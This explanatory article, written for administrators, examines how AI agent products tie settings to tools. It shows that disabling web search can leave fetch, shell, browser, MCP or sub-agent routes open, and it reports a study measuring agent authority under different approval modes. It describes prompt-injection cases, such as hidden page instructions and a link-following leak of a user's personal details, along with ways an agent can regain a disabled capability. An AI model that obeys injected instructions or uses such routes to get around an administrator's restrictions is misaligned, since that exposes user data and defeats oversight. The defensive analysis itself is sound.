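# Disabled features that leave their tools active: permission and configuration gaps in AI agent products

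## How a setting decides which tools a model can call

AI agent products for companies usually come with administrator settings, which may include a switch for web search. Suppose an administrator turns that switch off, then finds in a session log that the agent opened a public web page and used its text in an answer. The software may have worked as intended, because in some products searching the web and opening a web page are separate functions, and the switch controls only searching.

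An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and receive their results before it answers. A tool is a named function that the software runs when the model calls it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, a 2026 post by the company behind the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment (its files, websites and systems). A setting changes which of the model's tool calls the software will carry out, without changing the model.

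### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer.

Before the model gets the user's question, Codex assembles a request with the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tool definitions. Bolin's example from January 2026 lists four tools from three sources. Codex provides a shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, and a planning tool. OpenAI's servers provide web search. The fourth tool gives weather forecasts and comes from an outside server that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers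 that offer tools.

In the format set out in Anthropic's *Define tools*, each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs. The example below uses this format for a page-reading tool. Its two inputs are those that Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, recorded for WebFetch, a tool in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The description is simplified.

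```json
{
  "name": "WebFetch",
  "description": "Reads the page at an address and answers a question about it.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string" },
      "prompt": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["url", "prompt"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's servers turn tool definitions, which contain no program code, into text in the model's prompt. The model chooses among tools largely by reading their descriptions, and never receives the code behind them. An administrator who reads only the definition also cannot tell what else the function contacts when it runs.

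The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and values for its inputs. The software checks the call against the permission rules and may run the function, refuse, or ask the user first. It adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may call another tool. The turn ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that point, so the final message can be a small part of the turn.

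A setting can take effect at two points. The software can leave a tool's definition out of the list the model receives, so the model can't choose it, or it can refuse the call when it arrives. Claude Code does both, according to Anthropic's reference for its tools (December 2026). Its Monitor tool, for example, watches background processes and can run shell commands. If a rule against all shell commands exists when a session starts, the software leaves Monitor out of that session. If the user adds the rule mid-session, the software refuses the next Monitor call.

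A developer's control over a tool also depends on whose computer runs it. The application that uses the model runs shell commands and file edits itself, so it can inspect each call first. Anthropic runs the web search, web fetch and code execution tools it offers developers on its own servers, where one request can set off several searches before the application receives a response. Developers control those calls mostly through the request, by choosing whether to enable the tool and what limits to set.

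For the same reason, restrictions can cover fewer tools than they appear to. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can use. Bolin states that the sandbox applies only to that tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

An agent's *effective tool set* is the set of tools it can actually get executed in a given session, whatever the settings page shows. Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "Your exact tool set depends on your provider, platform, and settings," and some of these dependencies are hard to guess. On a Mac, Claude Code normally searches files through its shell tool, Bash, and leaves out two dedicated search tools, Glob and Grep. A rule that removes Bash brings those two back, so turning one tool off can turn others on, though in this case the added tools are harmless. The set can also change during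 a session without anyone changing a setting, because an MCP server can announce a new list of tools.

### Features and tools

A feature is a capability as the product names it for users. The model calls tools, and features do not correspond one to one with tools. The table draws on Anthropic's reference and OpenAI's developer guide to web search, both as of late 2026.

| What people see | Tool the model calls | What comes back to the model |
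|---|---|---|
| Web search in Claude Code | WebSearch | Titles and addresses of results |
| Reading a web page in Claude Code | WebFetch, in some sessions through a helper agent that the Agent tool starts | Usually an answer about the page, without its full text |
| Searching project files in Claude Code on a Mac | Bash | Matching file names or lines |
| Running commands in Claude Code | Bash | Whatever the command prints, which may be a downloaded web page |
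| Web search in OpenAI's developer interface | web_search | Search results, opened pages and passages found in them |

When a user asks Claude Code to look something up on the web, it often calls two tools, WebSearch to find URLs and WebFetch to read one of them. Bash supports several features, so removing it to disable one affects the others.

The last row shows why experience with one vendor is a poor guide to another. OpenAI's single web_search tool can search, open a page, and find text within a page, though the last two actions are available only with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Removing that tool also removes its ability to open pages. In Claude Code, a rule against WebSearch does not affect WebFetch. A settings page could use the label "web search" for either design.

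OpenAI's tool also has a switch, external_web_access, that determines whether it retrieves live pages or uses only stored copies. Live access is the default, and an older version of the tool ignores the switch. In Codex, administrators can limit web search to stored copies or disable it, but they have to configure network access separately, in its own group of settings.

The administrator in the opening example was probably concerned with an *outcome*, a result in the world that a setting is meant to allow or prevent, rather than with tools or features. Here, the outcome was text from a public web page reaching the model. A *route* is a tool, or a sequence of tools, that the agent can use to bring about that outcome. Fetching the page is one route, and downloading it with a shell command is another. Turning off a feature closes only the routes that the developers attached to its setting,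 so the outcome can still occur if another route remains open.

The tools a model can call can also depend on the *surface*, the place where a product runs, such as web chat, a desktop app, a browser extension or the command line. For example, even if an administrator puts a Claude Code policy file on every company laptop, the sessions that staff start on Anthropic's cloud machines will not read it.

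### Who sets what

The vendor first decides which tools exist, what each one does and which are on by default. It can also stop others from removing a tool. For example, Claude Code's EndConversation tool closes a session after persistent abuse or at the user's confirmed request. As of December 2026, no rule can remove it while any other tool remains. Anthropic says this is because such a safeguard works only if the session it applies to cannot turn it off.

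An administrator sets policy for an organization. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes several ways to deliver that policy, including a file on each machine, a device-management profile and Anthropic's web console. The policy overrides user and project settings, except for a few keys where a stricter setting at a lower level still applies. Only the Owner and Primary Owner roles can edit a policy delivered from Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*.

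Users have their own settings, which apply to all their projects or to one. In Anthropic's chat and desktop apps, they choose which tools to enable and whether an action always runs, waits for approval or stays blocked. They can also create a setting by answering a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* explains that when Claude Code asks whether it may run a shell command and the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves a standing permission in a file in the project folder. Users may give these answers little thought. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.

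People tend to overlook who wrote a project's configuration file. A software project can include a Claude Code settings file written by a colleague or a stranger, and everyone who copies the project gets the file's permissions, plugins and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session.

Claude Code now holds back some of these settings until the user says they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and a hook in them, which a stranger could have written, could run before the user was asked about trust. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by waiting to read project settings until the user accepts.

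Whoever runs a connected MCP server also has some influence, though they don't appear in any of these files. Anthropic's engineers note that a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after a user approves it.

### What a gap lets in and lets out

If an agent can still open web pages when an administrator believes it cannot, it may load unwanted content or leak private data.

Some unwanted content is wrong, or comes from a source that the organization did not want its staff to rely on. *Prompt injection* is more serious. Somebody hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as though its user had given them. Web pages are the obvious place to hide them, but any tool that returns outside text can also deliver them. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every malware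 check and still load a file with hostile instructions into the conversation, because the checks don't cover the files it loads.

Models have become much better at resisting this. Anthropic reported in the same post that, on a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt between them, their success rate rose to around 5–6%. An agent that reads many pages a day gives attackers many attempts, so a fetch tool left on unnoticed is still a real risk.

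An agent can leak private data just by fetching a web page, because the address it requests can contain that data. When a shopper searches an online shop for red shoes, those words often end up in the address of the results page, which is how the shop's server learns what to look for. Whoever runs a site receives the full address of each request and commonly keeps it in a log. If an agent requests an address that contains a customer's name, the site's owner receives the name, even if no page comes back. Such a tool is "read-only" in the sense that it doesn't change the website, but the term is misleading because the tool can still send information out.

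OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a prompt injection attack in which hostile text on a page induces the model to request an address containing private data. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background while the software loads an image or previews a link. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks that used automatic link previews in a locally run system. The attacks caused a hidden outgoing request with a probability of about 0.89, and checks that looked only at the agent's reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. The 0.89 figure is a poor guide to any commercial product, because models vary so much in how well they resist such attacks. The 95% figure generalizes better, since a reply need not mention a request that the software made.

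Vendors have responded by restricting which addresses an agent may request. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation in early 2026, Claude could not compose its own addresses and could fetch only those already in the conversation, such as in the user's message or in earlier search and fetch results. Anthropic still warned that some risk remained, and suggested disabling the tool entirely where leaks were a concern.

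In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described a vulnerability that Ayush Paul had found in the same tool in Claude's chat product. The tool could open links on pages it had already fetched, which allowed Paul's test site to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

OpenAI's software instead compares each address an agent tries to load with an index of public pages, which a separate crawler compiles without access to any user's data. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain anything from it. OpenAI also considered a list of trusted sites but found it insufficient, partly because many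 legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. For the index check, OpenAI claims only to protect against leaks through the address itself. It makes no promise about the page's text, which still reaches the model.

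## Web search off, web fetch on

If an agent has web fetch but no web search, the addresses its fetch tool accepts determine whether it can read only the pages its user chose or most of the public web. Users can't tell which from the label on the search switch.

### What each tool sends and returns

To search, the model writes a query and the software passes it to a search service, usually one that the vendor or an administrator chose in advance. ChatGPT workspaces for companies and universities may send queries to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* (August 2026) says that these queries are sent without account identifiers, device identifiers or IP addresses, though OpenAI may add an approximate location. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also uses Bing. Microsoft's *Manage public web access* (June 2026) says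 that Copilot's queries omit the user's identity and whole documents, but can draw on a document the user has open or mentions in the prompt.

A query can therefore reveal confidential details, but only to a known company. The sites in the results normally receive no information about the search, because the search service answers from its own index. The model gets back a short list of results. For example, when an organization runs Anthropic's desktop app with models hosted by a cloud provider such as Google or Amazon and connects its own search server, the app uses at most ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of up to 600 characters, according to Anthropic in December 2026.

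A fetch request goes to whoever runs the site at the requested address. In the same desktop app's Chat and Cowork modes (Cowork is for longer office tasks), the model supplies only the address and can't add a password or fill in a form. But the address itself can contain private data, and the organization's contract with its AI vendor doesn't bind the site that receives it. Anthropic offers some developers "zero data retention", which limits what Anthropic stores, but warns them that it doesn't cover what the sites keep.

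Other companies may also find out about a fetch. Before Claude Code's fetch tool contacts a site, it sends the site's name to Anthropic's servers to check it against a blocklist, unless an administrator has turned the check off. If OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, fails to extract a page's text, it can pass the request to an outside service called Firecrawl, according to OpenClaw's *Web fetch* (October 2026).

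Fetch also returns much more text than a search snippet contains. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and a long research paper about 125,000. A fetched page therefore has far more room for hidden instructions.

These differences make turning search off and leaving fetch on an odd choice for an administrator worried about leaks. It disables the tool that sends data to a recipient the organization knows, but keeps the one that can contact an attacker's site.

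### Why there are two tools

Open WebUI, a chat interface that organizations can host themselves, has separate tools for searching the web and fetching pages. The search tool returns titles, links and snippets, and the model opens a page only if the snippets don't answer the question. Open WebUI's *Agentic Web Search & URL Fetching* (November 2026) gives the advantage of this separation as letting the model choose which sources to read in full. Keeping the tools separate also makes citations more reliable. Models regularly attached a citation to text from a different search result, so Open WebUI no longer offers search results as citations, and the model has to open a page before it can cite it.

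The tools also need different infrastructure. Search requires an index of the web, while fetch requires little more than a network connection. Few companies maintain such an index, so many products buy search from someone else. In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, the cloud company that hosts the model usually runs the search, while the app on the user's computer fetches pages for Chat and Cowork. Customers of Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, have to connect a search service themselves.

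Fetch is also useful without search, since a user who pastes a link has already found the page. Google Cloud's *URL context* (June 2026) says developers can use Gemini's page-reading tool, URL context, with or without Google Search. If a developer enables both, the model may search and then read the pages it finds.

These are reasons to build two tools, but they don't require two settings. A single switch can control both.

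### How products tie the tools to settings

The table compares eight products, including Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The dates are those of the documentation.

| Product | Date | Control | Fetch when search is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chat | October 2026 | One "Web search" setting | Off |
| Kiro | November 2026 | One switch, named for both tools | Off |
| Open WebUI | November 2026 | One "Web Search" capability | Off |
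| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | August 2026 | One "Web search" setting | Probably off, but unstated for pasted links |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 2026 | A search policy and a user preference | Unclear |
| Claude Desktop on third-party providers | December 2026 | Separate entries for each tool | On, within other limits |
| OpenClaw | October 2026 | Separate keys for each tool | On |
| Gemini's developer interface | September 2026 | Separate tools in each request | On, if the developer includes it |

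In Claude's chat product, an owner of a Team or Enterprise account first has to enable web search for the whole organization. Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* (October 2026) describes web fetch as available to Claude when "Web search" is on. The setting also covers image results. The May 2026 version of the page, *Enabling and using web search*, describes the link between search and fetch in the same words.

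Individual users can normally turn search off for one chat, but those with what Anthropic calls the "new Claude experience" have no such toggle, and Claude searches when it finds that useful. They can ask Claude in the prompt not to search, but an instruction to the model is weaker than removing the tool.

Kiro has the clearest label of the eight. Its administrator switch is called "Web search and web fetch tools", and turning it off hides both. Both are on by default, and Kiro's command-line version notifies users when an administrator has disabled them, according to Kiro's *Web tools* (November 2026).

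ChatGPT's search setting seems to cover opening pages as well as searching. OpenAI describes the enabled state as letting ChatGPT "browse the internet", and turning search off may also disable features that depend on it, such as deep research. But OpenAI doesn't state what happens when a user pastes a link and asks for a summary with search off. The setting doesn't apply to third-party GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT made outside the workspace.

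Copilot's labels also leave it unclear whether turning off web search stops Copilot from opening pasted links. Microsoft's *Manage web searches in Copilot separately from optional connected experiences* describes an administrator policy called "Allow web search in Copilot". In July 2026, Microsoft began giving users a lasting "web content" preference that applies across Copilot's apps. "Web content" is closer to describing an outcome than "web search" is, but an administrator who needs certainty about pasted links would have to test one.

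In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, correct settings can still leave a gap when an administrator turns off web search but not web fetch. Administrators remove tools by adding their names, "WebSearch" and "WebFetch", to a list called disabledBuiltinTools, so adding only "WebSearch" leaves fetch in place. Chat and Cowork then refuse every fetch until the administrator lists the sites the app may reach. In Code sessions, which run Claude Code, the list of allowed sites doesn't block fetches from other sites, and in the default mode Claude Code doesn't ask the user before making them.

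Adding "WebFetch" to the disabled list doesn't always remove Web Fetch either. Some organizations route page requests through their own MCP server, for example to inspect them, and sessions that use that server keep Web Fetch. To remove it, the administrator must also delete the server's entry or block its fetch tool.

OpenClaw has separate keys for search and fetch, and its *Configuration* shows both as on by default. If an owner sets only the search key to false, the agent can still request any public address. OpenClaw blocks private addresses, such as those of machines on a company's internal network, unless the owner permits them. Owners who write a list of permitted tools can use the name "group:web", which covers search, fetch and a tool for searching the social network X.

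### An example with unrestricted fetch

Suppose an employee asks an agent whether a supplier has recalled any products recently. The administrator has removed search, but fetch accepts any public address. The agent can still:

- open any link that the employee includes in the question;
- open addresses that the model remembers from training, such as the supplier's home page or a government recall database;
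- guess an address from a pattern, since many sites build a page's address from its title;
- follow links from each page to others;
- load a search engine's results page by writing its address.

An agent that can fetch a search engine's results page largely regains the web search that the administrator turned off. The address of a results page often contains the search words, so the agent can write one that includes, for example, a supplier's name and the word "recall". If the page loads, the agent gets a list of results and can open them one by one. The employee who asked sees an answer much like one from an agent with search, while the session log shows several fetches and no searches.

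Searching through the fetch tool can be worse for privacy than using the official search tool. The search company receives the query without whatever protections the vendor arranged, such as OpenAI's removal of identifiers. If the fetch runs on the employee's computer, the search company also sees the IP address of the employee's connection.

Searching by fetching a results page doesn't always work. Neither Anthropic's fetch tool for developers nor OpenClaw's runs JavaScript, the code that many sites use to build a page in the visitor's browser, so some results pages come back nearly empty. Search engines also try to block automated visitors. But the agent needs only one search page that works, and many encyclopedias, library catalogues and government databases have their own search pages.

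This also requires the model to try fetching a search results page. Anthropic tells developers that Claude fetches when a request points to a specific page or document and answers general questions directly, so in ordinary use an agent without search might often answer from memory. Relying on that behavior to enforce the restriction offers little protection, because a user, or hidden instructions on a page the agent reads, can prompt it to load a results page.

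### The same example with addresses the user typed

Now suppose fetch accepts only addresses the employee has typed. If the question contains no link, the agent can't open anything. It has to answer from its training or ask the employee for a source.

If the employee pastes a link to the recall database's front page, the agent can read that page but can't follow its link to the supplier's entry. The agent also can't construct the address of a search results page, though the employee could run the search in a browser and paste the address. This limit makes the agent much less useful for research, but it ensures that a person chooses each source.

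It also prevents most leaks through web addresses. The software requires an exact match, so the agent can't add a customer's name to an address that the employee supplied. But the model still receives the page's text, including any hidden instructions. If the agent can send email, those instructions could lead it to leak data that way.

In practice, a limit to addresses the user has typed can also let in addresses the user has only pasted. If an employee pastes a long email containing six links into the chat, software that looks for addresses in the user's messages will find all six, including any the employee never noticed.

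### Rules on which addresses an agent may fetch

Willison (2025) found that the fetch tool Anthropic released for developers in September 2025 accepts addresses from the user's prompts, from search and fetch results, and from the results of tools that the developer's own application runs. If the application has a tool for reading email, the fetch tool accepts a link in a stranger's message. Willison was interested in a stricter rule that would allow only addresses from the user's prompts.

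The rule excludes addresses that come from the shell and code execution tools on Anthropic's servers. Otherwise, the model could use a short program to print any address, then fetch it. Anthropic also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data a single request can carry.

Under this rule, turning off search also limits what fetch can reach, because the model no longer gets addresses from search and can't write the address of a results page itself to find others. OpenClaw's documentation describes no comparable rule, so turning off its search tool doesn't limit fetch. The same settings, search off and fetch on, can therefore leave agents in different products with very different access.

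Ayush Paul's July 2026 finding concerned the part of the rule that accepted links from fetched pages. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, a short post with the same title as Paul's own account, Willison (2026) wrote that he had understood the rule in Claude's chat product to accept only addresses from the user or from search. A site's owner writes the links on its pages and can see which ones a visitor opens, so an agent can reveal information through its choice of links even if it never composes an address.

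Claude had access to the personal details that Paul's test site obtained because the chat product keeps information from past conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself and did not pay Paul a reward. Its fix also limits users, because Claude can no longer follow links on a page unless their addresses also come from the user or from search.

The fix did not reach every Anthropic product. In August 2026, Anthropic still told developers that the fetch tool accepted addresses from earlier fetch results. The tool also had no default limit on the number of fetches. Anthropic suggested that developers worried about leaks set a limit or restrict the tool to sites they know to be safe.

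OpenAI's rule, which checks each exact address against an index of public pages, gives different answers in some common cases:

- A user pastes a private link to a shared document. Anthropic's rule accepts it because the user supplied it. A crawler of public pages should never have recorded it, so OpenAI's software treats it as unverified.
- The model remembers the address of a well-known article that nobody has mentioned. Anthropic's software refuses the request, while OpenAI's can load the page automatically.
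- The model writes the address of a results page for an unusual query. Anthropic's software refuses, and OpenAI's is unlikely to find the address in its index.

OpenAI chose to check addresses partly to avoid needless warnings. It argues that a strict list of trusted sites would interrupt people so often that they would learn to click through without thinking. Even with the check, an agent's choice among public pages could reveal something to the owner of those pages.

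Either rule reduces the risk from a fetch tool that an administrator left on by mistake, but the agent can still read every page the rule permits.

### Offline web search

OpenAI also offers offline web search, which cuts live connections and lets ChatGPT search and open only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. To use a page that OpenAI hasn't stored, the user has to upload the file or paste the text. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* (August 2026) warns that stored pages may be out of date and may not show when OpenAI saved them. The feature is therefore unsuitable for confirming what a page contained on a particular day.

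Limiting ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages addresses leaks better than turning off search alone, because the site's owner doesn't receive a request. It doesn't help an administrator who wants to keep web text away from the model, and a stored page can contain hidden instructions just as a live one can.

Only some workspaces can use offline search. Certain regulated customers have it by default, and others can get it through Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people handling sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* states that browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the network OpenAI controls. The mode also disables deep research and agent mode. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* (December 2026), so an organization that uses both ChatGPT and Codex has to restrict Codex separately.

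### When fetch without search makes sense

An administrator may have good reasons to turn off search and keep fetch. A law firm might want its staff to choose every source but still let an agent summarize a court decision from a link. A company might let its agent read suppliers' websites but not send queries about unreleased products to a search engine. Whether the configuration achieves these aims depends on which addresses fetch accepts.

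| Reason for turning off search | Fetch accepts any public address | Fetch accepts only addresses from the user |
|---|---|---|
| People should choose the sources | Fails, because the model can find pages itself | Works |
| The agent should not send queries to search companies | Fails, because it can load a results page | Works |
| Private data should not leave in web requests | Fails | Mostly works |
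| No public web text should reach the model | Fails | Fails |

Unrestricted fetch defeats all four aims, although the model may not use it in every session. Limiting fetch to addresses the user provides gives the law firm and the company roughly what they wanted. The last aim also requires turning off fetch and other routes to the web, such as shell commands and browser tools.

Employees can search in a browser and paste the results into the chat, and no web setting can prevent this. Restricting the agent still serves the law firm's aim of having people choose the sources, because an employee who pastes a page has chosen it. It does less for the aim of keeping out all web text, which would also require rules for staff.

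Some products have no setting that limits fetch to the user's own links. In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, an administrator can approximate this limit by requiring the user's approval for every fetch. The user then sees each request before it goes out and can refuse a page the agent chose. This works only if users read the requests, which is doubtful given the high approval rate among Claude Code users.

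## Other routes to the same result

An agent may still be able to read public web pages after an administrator removes both web search and web fetch. In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, for example, users can set either tool to "Blocked" for their own sessions. New sessions then omit the tool, but Anthropic warns that "shell commands and browser tools still reach what your configuration allows."

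### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's *permission* from its *authority*. Permission covers the actions the program may perform on things it can access directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including by interacting with other programs. They adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder's 1979 work on how information moves through a system.

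Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, gives an example with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file, and Bob doesn't. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob sends. Bob therefore has the authority to change the password file without breaking any rule. An administrator who checked which programs may write to the file would find only Alice.

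Alan Karp gave a shorter example on a mailing list in August 2026. If someone has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, the caller has the authority to make that update. Both examples are informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of the two terms.

An agent's tool list shows its permissions. To work out the agent's authority, an administrator also has to know what each tool does when the model calls it. Bob could change the file only because Alice passed his text along, and if Alice had been more selective, he would have had less authority or none. Similarly, a shell tool gives an agent the authority to read web pages only if the tool will run a download command and has a network connection.

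Miller adds that a system's permissions depend on the level at which someone describes it, while authority stays the same. Claude Code has two web tools and OpenAI's developer interface has one, so their permission lists look different even when the agents can read the same pages.

The authority a task needs also depends on how a tool receives its inputs. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on a Unix computer. With cp, the program receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With cat, the shell can open both files first and pass only those two to the program. Cat can produce the same copy without the user's full access, although it normally runs with that access too.

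A fetch tool that accepts any address is like cp. The equivalent of cat would be software that retrieves only the page the user chose and gives the model its text, but no tool that takes an address.

### When an outcome is off

Let x be an outcome, and let R(x) be the set of routes by which an agent can bring it about under its current settings. Each route r is the set of tools it needs. Removing a tool t closes every route that includes t and leaves the rest:

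```
routes left after removing t = { r in R(x) : t is not in r }
```

The outcome is off only if no route to it is available. To turn it off by removing tools, an administrator has to remove at least one tool from every route.

Suppose an agent has five ways to read a public page. One uses a *sub-agent*, a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of a task.

| Route | Tools it needs | What else it needs |
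|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Fetch | An address that the tool accepts |
| Shell command | Shell | A network connection for the commands |
| Browser | Browser control | A browser on the user's computer or a server |
| MCP server | The server's page-reading tool | A server that can reach the web |
| Sub-agent | The tool that starts it, and the sub-agent's own fetch tool | Rules that let the sub-agent fetch |

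Removing fetch from the main agent leaves four other routes to a web page: the shell, browser control, the MCP server, and sub-agents. If the first three are also removed, the main agent can't open a page itself, but it can still start a sub-agent, which opens the page and reports what it found.

The sub-agent route needs both the tool that starts sub-agents and the sub-agent's fetch tool, so removing either one closes it. If the sub-agent also has a shell, though, removing only its fetch tool leaves another route open. Removing the tool that starts sub-agents is more reliable, but the agent then can't delegate any work.

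Changing the tools can also add routes. Removing one tool sometimes brings back others, as happens with Claude Code's file search tools, so an administrator has to work out R(x) again after each change.

An administrator can block a route without removing its tool, for instance by cutting off the shell's network access. In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, if an administrator removes the web tools and permits no outside sites, commands in the agent's sandboxed shell can reach only sites that a plugin has declared for its own command-line tool. Anthropic notes that in Code sessions on Windows, shell commands run without the sandbox and can reach any site the company's network allows. The same settings could therefore have different results on a Mac and a Windows laptop. On both machines, the agent can still call any MCP servers the administrator has provided.

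### What AuthorityLens measured

The test above treats each route as open or closed, but many products leave a route open and require someone to approve its use. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) measures both which outcomes an agent system can reach and how many participants each outcome requires. It covers 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

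The researchers wrote a list of 599 outcomes in seven groups. The largest group, with 146, concerns files and their contents. Others cover matters such as network services, user accounts, software releases and business records. Each entry specifies a result rather than a tool. A deletion counts only if the target files are gone and certain other files remain. A software release counts only if the running application changes, so updating its stored code isn't enough.

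For each configuration, the researchers read the product's source code, as of August 2026, to find which tools and approvals applied. They also ran the operations in controlled environments with made-up data and passwords. If a route needed approval, they gave it themselves and checked whether the route produced the result. When they found no working route, they recorded what blocked each candidate.

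The researchers call each participant a "principal", which may be the user, the main agent, a sub-agent or an AI reviewer that approves or refuses the agent's actions. For every outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of principals that could bring it about, meaning groups in which every member was needed.

A banking example in the paper shows why the size of the group matters. In one version of a bank's system, the employee handling a complaint has no access to payments, so nobody can compensate the client. In another, the employee can pay directly. In a third, the employee can request a payment, but a colleague has to approve it. The client can be compensated in both of the last two versions, but the third also prevents one person from paying alone.

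The researchers calculate three measures:

- *System Authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that a configuration can reach by any route.
- *Authority Separation* is the average size of the smallest group needed, counting only reachable outcomes. A value of 1 means that a single participant can bring about every one of them.
- *Principal Authority* describes one participant. It scores 1 for an outcome the participant can bring about alone, 1/2 if the smallest group that needs it has two members, 1/3 for three, and 0 if no such group exists. The measure is the average over all 599 outcomes.

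In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, for example, the agent can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 only with the user's approval. Its Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. The user brings about none of the outcomes alone, so the user's score is (279/2) / 599, or 0.233.

The table gives the results of Chen and colleagues for all 13 configurations, two pairs of which have identical figures.

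| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | One participant | Two | Three | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval and Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build and Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
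| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan with Model Review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

**Codex.** The main effect of "Full Access" is to remove the second participant from 279 outcomes. That participant is the user in "Ask for approval" and an AI reviewer called Guardian in "Approve for me". "Full Access" adds only two outcomes, changing a password and activating membership of a user group, although its name suggests that the agent can do much more than in the other modes.

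An administrator who turns on AI review in Codex also adds a component, Guardian, that can act on its own. Codex runs Guardian with a profile meant to be read-only, yet Guardian could produce 134 outcomes without the main agent. Most were reads, but 27 changed something, such as the state of a terminal session.

**OpenCode.** OpenCode's Plan mode is mainly for planning, and its main agent can't normally use the built-in file editor. The agent can still change files through the shell or pass work to sub-agents that have the editor, though a user might reasonably expect files to stay as they are. Plan and Build reach the same 537 outcomes, and a single participant can bring about each one.

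Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but this one removes the shell and reduces the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. The two products' Plan modes have very different effects, mostly because of the shell, which lets an agent run programs that edit files, query databases, contact websites and install software. The number of tools on a settings page is therefore a poor guide to an agent's authority, since removing ten narrow tools may matter less than removing the shell.

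Among Gemini CLI's other modes, Default requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, Auto-edit for 382 and Yolo for seven. Model Review adds an AI reviewer to almost every route but closes none, so the number of reachable outcomes stays the same. Eleven outcomes are not reviewed because they are complete before the review happens.

These results mean that a settings page should describe modes that add approvals differently from modes that remove routes. An approval step protects an organization only if the reviewer sometimes refuses, and Claude Code users rarely do. Removing every route works even if nobody reads the approval prompts carefully.

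### Sub-agents

A second agent can make a system safer or just add another way to do the same thing. Chen and colleagues call it "authority separation" when the second agent must agree to an action, and "authority replication" when it can act on its own. Most of the sub-agents in the three products replicate authority.

In Codex, each sub-agent inherits the main agent's permissions and approval rules, so it has the same authority as the main agent no matter how many sub-agents are running.

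OpenCode's Explore sub-agent is meant for looking through a project's code, but because it has a shell, it can produce all 537 outcomes on its own. In Plan mode, some sub-agents also have the file editor that the main agent lacks. A restriction on the main agent's tools may therefore not apply to the sub-agents it starts.

Gemini CLI limits some of its sub-agents more tightly. Its Generalist sub-agent can bring about the same outcomes as the main agent wherever the shell is available. Investigator can bring about only 69 of the 599 outcomes, all involving reading, and CLI Help can bring about none. With Model Review on, Generalist and Investigator also need the reviewer for most of what they do.

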